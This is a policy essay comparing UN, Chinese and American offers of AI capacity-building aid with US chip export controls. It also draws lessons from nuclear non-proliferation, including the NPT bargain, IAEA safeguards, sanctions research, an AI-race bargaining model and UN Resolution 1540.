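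To reach the UN's tier 4, a country has to build the capacity to train large models and invest in advanced hardware. The United States tried to block this with the Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the chips that most countries could buy.

The two policies can also conflict at the bottom of the scale. If a UN fund bought a few dozen H100s for a university in Haiti, which is in D:5, the supplier would need a licence, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial. For tiers 0 and 1, the report recommends a small amount of local computing power supplemented by cloud services. The university could therefore avoid the licensing problem by renting what it needs from abroad, and it would stay well below BIS's limit of about 758 H100s.

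### The United Nations' proposed fund

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. China initiated it and it passed by consensus, as the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, notes. Such resolutions are not binding and do not come with a budget.

Funding for capacity-building was left to a separate process. In September 2024 a UN advisory body of outside experts proposed a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". That month governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they asked Guterres to suggest voluntary ways to finance capacity-building, taking the proposed fund into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. Guterres delivered his report on the options in July 2025. In a speech published by the United Nations, he listed them as philanthropic money, loans on easy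 terms, computing credits, shared regional centres and fellowships.

In February 2026, Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target for the proposed fund was $3 billion, less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). This was the amount he hoped to raise, not a total of pledges, and he was still calling for the fund's creation. South Asian Herald (2026) adds that member states had by then formed a network to exchange experience on AI capacity-building, which costs much less than a fund.

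The fund's $3 billion is a small sum for hardware, though it seems large for training and regulators. The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed spent more than that on Nvidia chips in two years. Divided equally among the 114 or so countries without a strategy, the fund would provide about $26 million each. That is near the bottom of Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a national fallback, so a country's share might buy one modest installation and leave nothing to pay people to supervise it.

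The same $26 million would go much further in an export-control office, where it would pay for 50 inspectors for more than ten years if each cost $50,000 a year including equipment. But voluntary financing is a poor way to fund inspectors, because they need salaries every year and a donor can lose interest after the first. It suits a data centre better, since a donor can pay for the building once.

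### What governments asked for

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars. Organisations and individuals had sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

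It is unclear from the ranking whether governments had data centres or regulators in mind, because "capacity-building" covers both. A sceptic could conclude that they want the technology and will worry about the dangers later, especially since the UN's own scientific panel had warned a week earlier that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. A more sympathetic explanation is that a minister in a country with no AI laboratory can do very little about loss of control, and may think a safety rule is useless until somebody in the ministry can apply it.

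The legal scholars found that access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, was the only recurring theme in the Geneva speeches likely to produce commitments. Countries divided over human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them, but the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not. Speakers said very little about a forum for preventing AI from endangering peace or security.

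The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) traces this difficulty to the Dialogue's universal membership, which gives the process its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on anything of substance. The next session, in New York in May 2027, is unlikely to produce a conduct test for aid, because the governments that would fail the test will help write the conclusions.

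The UN offers some help specifically with governing AI. At an event in September 2026, it introduced the Blueprint for National AI Strategies, an interactive method for taking a government from a first mandate to an adopted, costed strategy. Lesotho was the first country to use it. *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, reports that Lesotho started with the question of access to computing power, given its limited energy and water, which is about using AI rather than governing it.

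A published strategy may change little by itself, but the requirement to cost the plan is an improvement, because a minister who has to enter a figure for the regulator's salaries will at least notice if they have been left out. The choice of speakers for the launch was less reassuring. A G42 executive sat on the panel and a Microsoft manager moderated it. Both companies sell computing power to governments and know a great deal about running data centres, but neither has much reason to tell Lesotho to hire inspectors first.

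### China's training places

China helps partly through its own aid and partly through an international organisation. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi promised in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 to provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He also promised that China would develop centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and would let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system.

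China's 5,000 places come to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries in the Group of 77 if they were spread evenly. That is few for a national workforce, but it could make a large difference to a small regulator or a ministry with only three security engineers.

The effect of the training depends on what the courses teach and how long they last. Xi's pledge combines training and seminar places in one total, so a place at a three-day seminar could count as much as a year of study. The pledge also does not separate places for learning to use AI from places for learning to govern it. The World Internet Conference says China's earlier workshops covered development, governance and application, but does not give proportions.

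MAZU is the easiest part to assess because it helps a country use AI and has no obvious military value. Better flood warnings can save lives under any government, so a donor worried about proliferation could support many such projects even in countries it distrusts. The six regional centres may be equally harmless, or they may serve to promote Chinese suppliers' products, depending on what they install.

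### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before Xi's speech, 29 states signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body meant to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analyses the treaty article by article. Any state may apply to join, the treaty sets no membership criteria, and the members' Council approves applications. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include capacity-building, joint research, open-source development and a platform to match supply with demand among members. It is also supposed to align members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards.

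The restriction to civilian AI would be hard to enforce. A course on training image-recognition models is equally useful to a hospital and to an army looking for tanks in satellite photographs. Nuclear aid has the same problem, but it comes with inspectors. The WAICO treaty creates only a Council and a Secretariat, although the Council may set up further bodies.

Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates the world's mail. The scale has ten classes and an extra one for the poorest countries. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects and, if the Council agrees, take money from companies, individuals and other governments. The treaty does not set a budget, so a poor country will pay a little to join without knowing what it will get. However, Xi offered the 5,000 training places to developing countries in general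 and did not require membership.

China hosts the organisation, but other members can outvote it. The Council decides by consensus where it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, with a quorum of two thirds of all members. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 of those could carry a decision against China's wishes. In practice, members might hesitate to outvote the country that provides the headquarters and probably much of the expertise.

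Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By November the ministry counted 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, Xinhua reported. The Russian government accepted the treaty later that month, according to the Russian business site Klerk. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, so it needs at most one more. Magliveras sees a risk in this low threshold, because WAICO could start work with three members and stay small if the others are slow to ratify. An organisation of China, Russia and one other country would have trouble claiming to speak for the developing world.

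### The overlap with American lists

RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, listed all 29 original signatories. Seven of them are in Country Group D:5, namely China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Myanmar (which BIS calls Burma), Nicaragua and Venezuela. Iran and Sudan, also in D:5, signed two weeks later. Of the six countries of concern under the Justice Department's data rule, only North Korea did not sign in July.

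An American official could reasonably worry that if WAICO's members share training methods and help one another find suppliers, Russia and Iran will benefit along with Kenya and Senegal. The treaty gives no grounds for excluding Russia or Iran. The risk is limited, though, because China and Russia can already exchange engineers without a new organisation, and much of what a course would teach is already public.

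Membership is much weaker evidence about the other signatories. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil signed in July, and BIS put all three on its diversion list in November. The traffic in chips explains the list better than punishment for signing does, because BIS also listed Singapore and Thailand, which did not sign in July, while Kenya and South Africa signed and are not on the list. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the opening ceremony in Shanghai, but so did Guterres, so attending meant little more than courtesy.

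The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* also doubts that the signatures show which side a country is on. Five ASEAN members signed on the first day and the others did not, which the newspaper attributes to differing development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships. Viet Nam and Brunei signed on 31 July, bringing the number to seven. Viet Nam's signature supports the newspaper's reading, since the country has a long-running territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea.

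A Malaysian official can attend a seminar in Shanghai and still help American inspectors count servers in Johor. If BIS held the seminar against Malaysia when reviewing licence applications, it would be judging political alignment while claiming to judge the risk of chip diversion, much as it seems to have done when it chose the countries in the Diffusion Rule's top tier.

### American exports

President Trump started the American AI Exports Program with an executive order in July 2025. Under the order, groups of companies put together complete packages of chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. They propose which countries to sell to and what government support they need. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals in consultation with other departments. Companies whose packages are chosen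 can then seek federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk and money for feasibility studies. The order does not set a total for this support.

Companies submit the applications, so a government qualifies only if one of them wants to sell to it. This favours countries with money and reliable electricity over those in the UN's tier 0. The packages must also comply with American export controls, which rules out most sales to D:5 countries.

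It is debatable whether a subsidised sale is assistance. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets the usual rules for counting aid, excludes official export credits because their purpose is commercial. It might be fairer to count only the subsidy. Suppose a government borrows $100 million for five years to buy an American package, pays 4 per cent interest where a commercial bank would have charged 9, and repays the loan at the end. It would save $5 million a year in interest, and only the five-year total of $25 million would count as assistance.

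Even the $25 million may be too high. The OECD has found that aid tied to the donor's own suppliers typically raises the cost of goods by 15 to 30 per cent. At that rate, the government in the example would overpay by between $13 million and $23 million, and most of the benefit would go to the American companies. The markup might be smaller for AI, because many buyers would choose Nvidia's chips anyway, but a buyer that would have been happy with a free Chinese model gains less.

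Some Chinese help is open to the same objection. WAICO's platform for matching supply and demand sounds much like export promotion, and a country that learns AI on Chinese systems is more likely to buy them. One difference is that the best Chinese models have published weights, so a country can keep running them without paying anyone or asking permission.

The second American initiative, Pax Silica, is a group of states that the State Department organised in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips to data centres. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, and the UAE and India joined early in 2026. The members were useful to Washington because they had factories, minerals, engineers or capital, so the group has little to offer a country that has none of these. Membership also did not protect Singapore, which BIS put on the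 diversion list eleven months after it signed.

The closest thing to American help for an unable state is the State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme, which since the 1990s has helped foreign governments write laws on strategic trade, set up licensing offices and train customs officers. It grew out of the fear that weapons materials would leak from the former Soviet Union, and its budget has generally been in the tens of millions of dollars a year for dozens of countries. A course that teaches inspectors to recognise centrifuge parts could also teach them to recognise an eight-chip server. Tracing who rents the server would take different skills, such as reading company records and cloud contracts.

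This would be the obvious programme to extend to Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand if they asked for it. It would cost very little compared with the chips at stake, since a single GB300 server rack sells for millions of dollars. Better controls would also make a listed country's companies more likely to get licences.

### How much pays for governing AI

The three sponsors' offers compare as follows:

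| | United Nations | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Developing countries, by need | Developing countries for training; any state for WAICO | Countries that American companies propose to sell to |
| What it offers | Grants, loans, computing credits, regional centres, fellowships | Training, six regional centres, weather warnings | Loans, guarantees and insurance for buying American systems |
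| Stated size | $3 billion target | 5,000 places in five years | No fixed total |
| Main condition | None on conduct in the five tiers | None on conduct in the treaty | The buyer takes an American package that meets export rules |

None of the three main offers sets aside a share for regulators, incident response or testing. The UN's comes closest, because it treats national strategies and training for policymakers as separate needs, and Guterres has listed safety standards among the gaps to close. How much of China's offer goes to these areas depends on the courses it provides. The American packages include security for the systems being sold, which protects the buyer from hackers but does not help it set up a regulator. Most American funding for governance is in the border-security programme, which the 2025 order did not create.

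A donor could correct this at low cost by reserving a fixed share of its funding for governance. A tenth of a $3 billion fund would provide $300 million, or about $2.6 million for each of the 114 countries without a strategy. That would employ ten people in each country for five years at $50,000 a year per person. They could check what a data centre's operator has told its suppliers about its tenants, report a break-in to other governments, and read a contract before a minister signed it, though they could not test a frontier model.

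Results are scarce, partly because the programmes are new. The sponsors can count signatures, participants and submissions, and Lesotho has tried the UN's Blueprint, but none of this shows that a government can do something it could not do before. The Montreal Protocol is a better model because its reporting requirement showed which members needed help and let donors check whether the help had worked. A similar measure for AI chips might be the share of large data centres whose owners and tenants the government can name. Malaysia's new disclosure rule will produce some of that information even without a donor.

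### Whether aid buys alignment

Critics of WAICO see it as a way for China to gather votes. Magliveras cites the suggestion that China will use the organisation's work to influence discussions at the UN, and thinks its promoters are mainly interested in Asian and African states, which carry great weight in the General Assembly. According to Fortune (2026), observers saw WAICO as a response to the United States. The treaty lends the critics some support, because a body that aligns its members' technical standards could make Chinese equipment the natural choice for ministries for a generation.

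China responds that developing countries asked for help and rich ones did not provide it. Xi called WAICO a response to "the call of the Global South" and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", plainly referring to American export controls. Capacity reports that Chinese state media describe the country's AI policy as a reply to an American-led "AI Iron Curtain". China can also cite Guterres, who called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

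WAICO's main strength is that it places few conditions on its members. Its treaty does not require them to give up American chips or models, and a country can withdraw with a year's notice. By contrast, the Emirati company G42 had to give up Chinese equipment and investments to satisfy Washington. But Myanmar's military government can also join WAICO on the same terms as Kenya, which is a drawback of having so few conditions.

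The United States is more open about its aim. The July 2025 order was meant to spread American technology and standards and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios argued that buyers benefit too, because a country gains real independence by owning and using the best technology rather than waiting to build everything itself. Four months later, Anthropic had to switch off its two newest models for everyone, including paying customers in allied countries. A government that had bought a package built around those models would have lost access to them, so the purchase would still have left it dependent on the Commerce Department.

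The UN is less open to the charge because no single government controls it. Guterres told the New Delhi summit that AI's future could not be left to "a handful of countries" or "the whims of a few billionaires". Yet the proposed fund would depend on voluntary contributions, and the governments and companies able to contribute billions are mostly the ones he was warning about. A donor that contributes computing credits also chooses which provider's computers the recipient will use.

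Recipients seem to be taking help from whoever offers it. Lesotho signed the WAICO treaty in July, and by September it had also become the first country to use the UN's Blueprint. Senegal also signed, and its telecommunications minister appeared on the same UN panel. How quickly these governments accepted a second offer suggests that aid does not secure their exclusive loyalty. Dependence could still grow later, once a ministry's records, staff and software are all tied to one supplier and switching becomes expensive.

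A recipient can limit that risk by asking for help that works with any supplier. A testing laboratory in Nairobi could examine both Chinese and American models, and officials trained to read cloud contracts could review those from either country's companies. Sponsors have less incentive to fund this kind of help than a data centre that uses their own country's equipment, because a competent laboratory might advise the government to buy from another supplier.

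## Nuclear technology in exchange for inspection

The United Nations and China offer help with AI while placing almost no conditions on recipients' conduct. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), by contrast, requires a state without the bomb to promise never to get one and to accept inspection. In return, the state gains access to nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Many proposals for governing AI borrow this exchange, including MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would halt dangerous AI development but preserve access to safe applications.

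### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as reproduced by UNODA, gives different duties to states with and without nuclear weapons. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give these weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to acquire or make them, or seek help in doing so.

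Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are accounting checks and inspections that show whether a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. They apply to all the material in a state's peaceful programme, wherever the state keeps it. Article III also forbids members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material.

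In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help others develop it where they can, especially developing countries. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. A member can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea did in 2003 before it tested a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union originally wanted a narrower treaty. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) recounts that by the end of 1966 the two had agreed to ban the transfer of weapons technology. Many other governments refused to accept a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them unless they got something in return, and the promises of peaceful technology came out of that dispute. The historian Dane Swango doubts that this was a real bargain, because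 Washington had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb and also helped some that stayed outside the treaty. But the promise could have persuaded states to join even if Washington never meant to reward each of them.

The IAEA provides some of the promised help through its technical cooperation programme. In 2010 it spent $114 million on 890 projects, an average of about $128,000 each. The projects included cancer-treatment training in Latin America and a study of nuclear power in Pakistan. Pakistan has never joined the treaty, so a state could get the agency's help without accepting the treaty's obligations.

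Exporters gradually tightened their own terms. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device it called peaceful, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting states then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the United States began requiring buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992.

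### How states were classified

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualifies because it tested a bomb in 1964. India first tested one in 1974, so it cannot qualify however well it behaves. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to judge a government's intentions, but it rewards the states that built the bomb first. An AI treaty with a similar cut-off would probably favour the United States and China.

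Inspection can also change how other governments treat a state. The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of 35 member states, which can find that a government has broken its safeguards agreement and refer it to the UN Security Council. South Africa improved its position by dismantling its six bombs, joining the treaty in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons, and letting inspectors check its records.

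Under a basic safeguards agreement, inspectors depend heavily on what a government declares. Carl Robichaud notes in Asterisk magazine that in the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered secret plutonium work in Romania and North Korea and a hidden weapons programme in Iraq. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. About 140 states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary, so a government that is hiding nuclear work can decline it.

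The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule barred most nuclear sales to India because India kept its military facilities closed to inspectors. In September 2008 the group changed India's classification by exempting it from the rule, at Washington's urging. India had agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. It also had a much better record than Pakistan of keeping nuclear technology from third countries. But the group set no general criteria that Pakistan or Israel could try to meet, and Washington plainly wanted India as a strategic partner.

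Politics shaped nuclear assistance long before 2008. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers tended to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies tended to help other democracies. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation explained who got help.

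The treaty has no category for a state too weak to guard its own nuclear material. The Security Council took up that problem separately in Resolution 1540.

### Pressure on allies

South Korea and Taiwan began nuclear weapons programmes despite their close ties to the United States. Both then started building nuclear power stations that depended on American supplies, which gave Washington a way to stop the weapons programmes. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, describes a 1977 meeting at which most of the Taiwanese officials present favoured accepting American demands. They expected nuclear power to provide half of Taiwan's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel.

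Canada threatened to withhold reactors from South Korea unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used fuel. Washington also threatened to withdraw aid and military protection from both governments, so the fuel was only part of the pressure. Both abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

Sweden had hoped to get plutonium for bombs as a by-product of nuclear power. It then found that the cheapest reactors needed American enriched uranium, which came with inspections. Miller treats Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea as easy cases because all three were friendly to the United States.

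The United States has since persuaded some partners to accept stricter limits than the treaty requires. In exchange for civil nuclear cooperation, the United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 not to make its own nuclear fuel, and Taiwan later accepted the same condition, as Cleary notes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. The condition matters because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb.

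### Whether civil help spread the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. That is encouraging, but the treaty's promise to share nuclear technology may have undermined its goal of limiting the spread of weapons.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compared countries' civil nuclear agreements with their later weapons programmes. States that received civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced military threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. The study also found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, so the two halves of the bargain seem to have had opposite effects.

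A 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which Miller cites, found a similar problem with the IAEA's own aid. They compared the agency's national projects from 1972 to 2010 with the dates of weapons programmes. States that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, for example with uranium exploration, were more likely to be seeking nuclear weapons. These projects made up less than 6 per cent of the agency's project spending in 2010, so most of its aid was for less worrying uses. In Pakistan, however, a former inspector said that all the uranium in the weapons programme came from sources developed with the agency's help.

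This correlation could arise because aid makes a bomb easier to build, or because governments that already want a bomb ask for more aid. Brown and Kaplow thought both happened. The agency would have helped a weapons programme either way, but only the first explanation implies that aid leads states with no plans for a bomb to pursue one.

In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) challenged Fuhrmann's article in the journal that had published it. Kroenig's research concentrates on a much narrower kind of help, namely weapon designs, bomb material, and plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. If the danger lies mainly in that kind of help, suppliers can withhold a short list of technologies and still train doctors and reactor engineers.

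Miller studied nuclear power programmes specifically. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it began seeking nuclear weapons. The number of programmes in the table is calculated from his percentages.

| Country's situation in a given year | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
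| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| One operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Reactors seem to slightly lower the risk of a weapons programme if only working ones are counted, and to raise it if those still under construction are included. But the comparison depends on very few cases. Miller then ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for differences such as wealth, industry or military threats. None showed a clear effect in either direction. With so few weapons programmes, the models could easily have missed a moderate effect, as he partly acknowledges, though they are better evidence against a large one.

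He suggests that reactors make a bomb easier to build but also attract attention. In 60 declassified assessments, American intelligence underestimated 15 per cent of weapons programmes in countries with reactors built or under construction, and 52 per cent in countries without them. It overestimated 48 per cent of programmes in countries with reactors, compared with 15 per cent in countries without them. A country with large, visible data centres might similarly find it harder to hide a dangerous AI project and be more likely to face a false accusation.

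Fuhrmann's and Miller's results are easier to reconcile than they first appear because the two counted different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than twenty countries in his later data signed one on nuclear power without starting to build a power reactor. If relations with the supplier sour, a trained physicist keeps the training, but a power station needs more fuel. By the same reasoning, giving access to a hosted AI model is safer than giving its weights, because the supplier can end the access, as Anthropic did with two models in June.

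Dependence did not stop India, Pakistan and South Africa from using nuclear power programmes to justify building plants that later produced bomb material. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived the sanctions when other foreign-policy aims seemed more important.

### Which states sanctions deter

Sanctions against countries that have already started a weapons programme usually fail. Reviewing a later book by Miller in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Fuhrmann reports that such sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases. But this record leaves out governments that never started a programme because they expected to be punished.

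Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for those missing cases in global data from 1950 to 2000. From the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection mostly did not pursue nuclear weapons. The states that still pursued them were isolated and had less to lose. South Korea and Taiwan fit this account because they started their weapons programs before the threat became credible and gave them up once it did.

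The effect of American sanctions is hard to separate from other changes in the 1970s, when suppliers were tightening their export rules and many more states were joining the treaty. But Miller also examined the South Korean and Taiwanese decisions directly, which makes his explanation more convincing than the timing alone would.

He argues in his book that rewards work less well than sanctions. The political scientist Andrew Coe objects in the Saunders and colleagues roundtable that a reward for stopping should work much like a penalty for continuing, if it is large enough and credible to the government. Coe thinks rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to get them whether or not they stopped. A donor of AI chips would have the same problem if it delivered them before asking for safeguards.

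If this pattern holds for AI, threats should work best on governments that depend on American technology and have not yet built a dangerous capability. Malaysia fits that description much better than China, so failing to stop China would be little evidence about whether the same threat could influence Malaysia. The target also has to believe the penalty will end if it complies. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief, with government export credits if necessary.

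### A model of trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager ask when the leader in an AI race would gain by sharing technology with a rival that agrees to stop competing. Their model has two states and many rounds. In each round, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later round, and the loser is harmed. At the end of each round, the leader can share some of its knowledge with the laggard.

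Under the proposed bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes and the sharing stops for good.

In one of their examples, each discovery is worth 0.9 a round. A state that holds a discovery alone gets the full value, and two states that both hold it get 0.45 each. Suppose the leader has five discoveries, the laggard has three of them, and the leader makes a sixth. The leader's benefit per round, before research costs, will be:

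If it shares one: (4 × 0.45) + (2 × 0.9) = 3.6

If it shares nothing: (3 × 0.45) + (3 × 0.9) = 4.05

The leader gains 0.45 a round by keeping everything, but this restarts the race. In this example, the loser of the race loses 4 a round and the winner gains 1. Both sides prefer the bargain when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is only one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather race. If the gap is three or more, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

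If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, no gap between the leader and the laggard produces a deal, because the leader no longer fears losing enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier. If ordinary AI brings only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader may share even with a distant laggard, to keep it from doing risky research of its own.

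The leader could offer money instead, and in some cases that works better. But a leader that pays without sharing technology keeps pulling ahead, and may eventually have no reason to go on paying. A laggard that sees this coming will refuse the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

The bargain can sometimes hold even if the leader cannot detect secret research, because the laggard gains too little from cheating when transformative AI is far away or accidents are frequent or costly. Stafford and Trager still expect real agreements to need some way to catch large violations.

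They see the nuclear treaty as an example of the Goldilocks effect. The superpowers offered civil technology because several states were close to being able to build a bomb, and most of the others were far enough from that point to accept the offer. This explanation fits the negotiations fairly well, though military alliances also gave many of those states a reason not to build a bomb.

For non-proliferation, the model's most doubtful assumption is that technology the leader has already tested causes no harm when the laggard uses it. That may be reasonable for accidents, but a hostile government could use a reliable hacking system to attack the country that supplied it. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about loss of control than about cyberattack. Under the model, a leader also has little reason to help a country like Lesotho unless an accident there could do serious harm elsewhere.

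### What inspectors can measure

Nuclear inspection works partly because bomb material is physical and hard to make. Fuel for most power reactors contains about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Inspectors can measure this difference and weigh the material. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb.

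Model weights are much harder to track than uranium. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying a model, unlike stealing uranium, leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds the weights where they should be can't tell from that how many other copies exist.

Inspectors can count AI chips, much as they account for uranium, but a count does not show what the chips are doing. Inspectors face a similar problem at enrichment plants and deal with it by sampling the output. For AI, they would have to examine what the chips had computed, which could expose patients' records or a company's secrets.

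Even if AI inspections were possible, inspectors would need to know what to forbid. Robichaud points out in Asterisk that the IAEA can rely on a shared understanding of how to run a reactor safely and which activities lead towards a bomb. There is no comparable consensus on AI, and a civilian system that escapes control could be as dangerous as a military one. He still considers computing power the most likely point of control. Nuclear inspection took about three decades to become strong, he notes, and AI governance may not have that long.

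### The 2026 review conference

Members of the treaty review it about every five years. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, as Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on it, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under safeguards. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural text on improving the reviews.

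Because the conference works by consensus, Iran could block any criticism of itself. The IAEA's board can decide by vote, and it had already found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. An AI body that had to identify violators would need a similar power to act without the accused state's consent. It would also have to persuade governments that inspection is safe. Iran's complaint about the attacks could make other governments wonder whether opening a site to inspectors exposes it to bombing, although the attackers could answer that Iran had broken the rules first.

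The failure did not end the treaty or its inspections, and the next review is due in 2031. But the conference showed how little the promise of disarmament binds the nuclear powers. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals from the draft. Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and three other states complained that the five had shown too little flexibility. A government that gave up training advanced AI in return for a similar promise from the United States and China would be wise to insist on a deadline.

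## Resolution 1540 and the money-laundering lists

The negotiators of the nuclear treaty worried mainly about governments that wanted a bomb, but smugglers can also work through countries whose governments do not want one. In October 2003, American and European officials diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. A Malaysian factory had made the parts for the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer, and the shipment had passed through Dubai. The Malaysian police concluded that the manufacturer had not known what the parts were for. Malaysia was not seeking a bomb, but it had no general law controlling exports of such goods.

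In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which forbids states to help terrorists, smugglers and other non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to outlaw such activity, guard dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains that the resolution binds every UN member but does not authorise force, so its effect would depend largely on a monitoring committee and the states that support it. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, partly to meet these duties.

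### The reporting matrix

The committee keeps a matrix for each country, a long form that records the country's laws and enforcement measures. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, a group of experts fills it in, mostly from the government's own reports, and the committee approves it. The experts look for gaps that outside help could fill. The committee publishes a matrix only with the state's consent, and the state can correct it (International Peace Institute, 2012).

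The committee does not treat the matrix as a measure of compliance, and it has no blacklist. This probably makes governments more willing to report, but it also makes the matrix a poor way to tell an unwilling state from an unable one. The box for export penalties would be empty whether a country has nobody to draft the law or a minister is blocking it to protect a family exporting firm.

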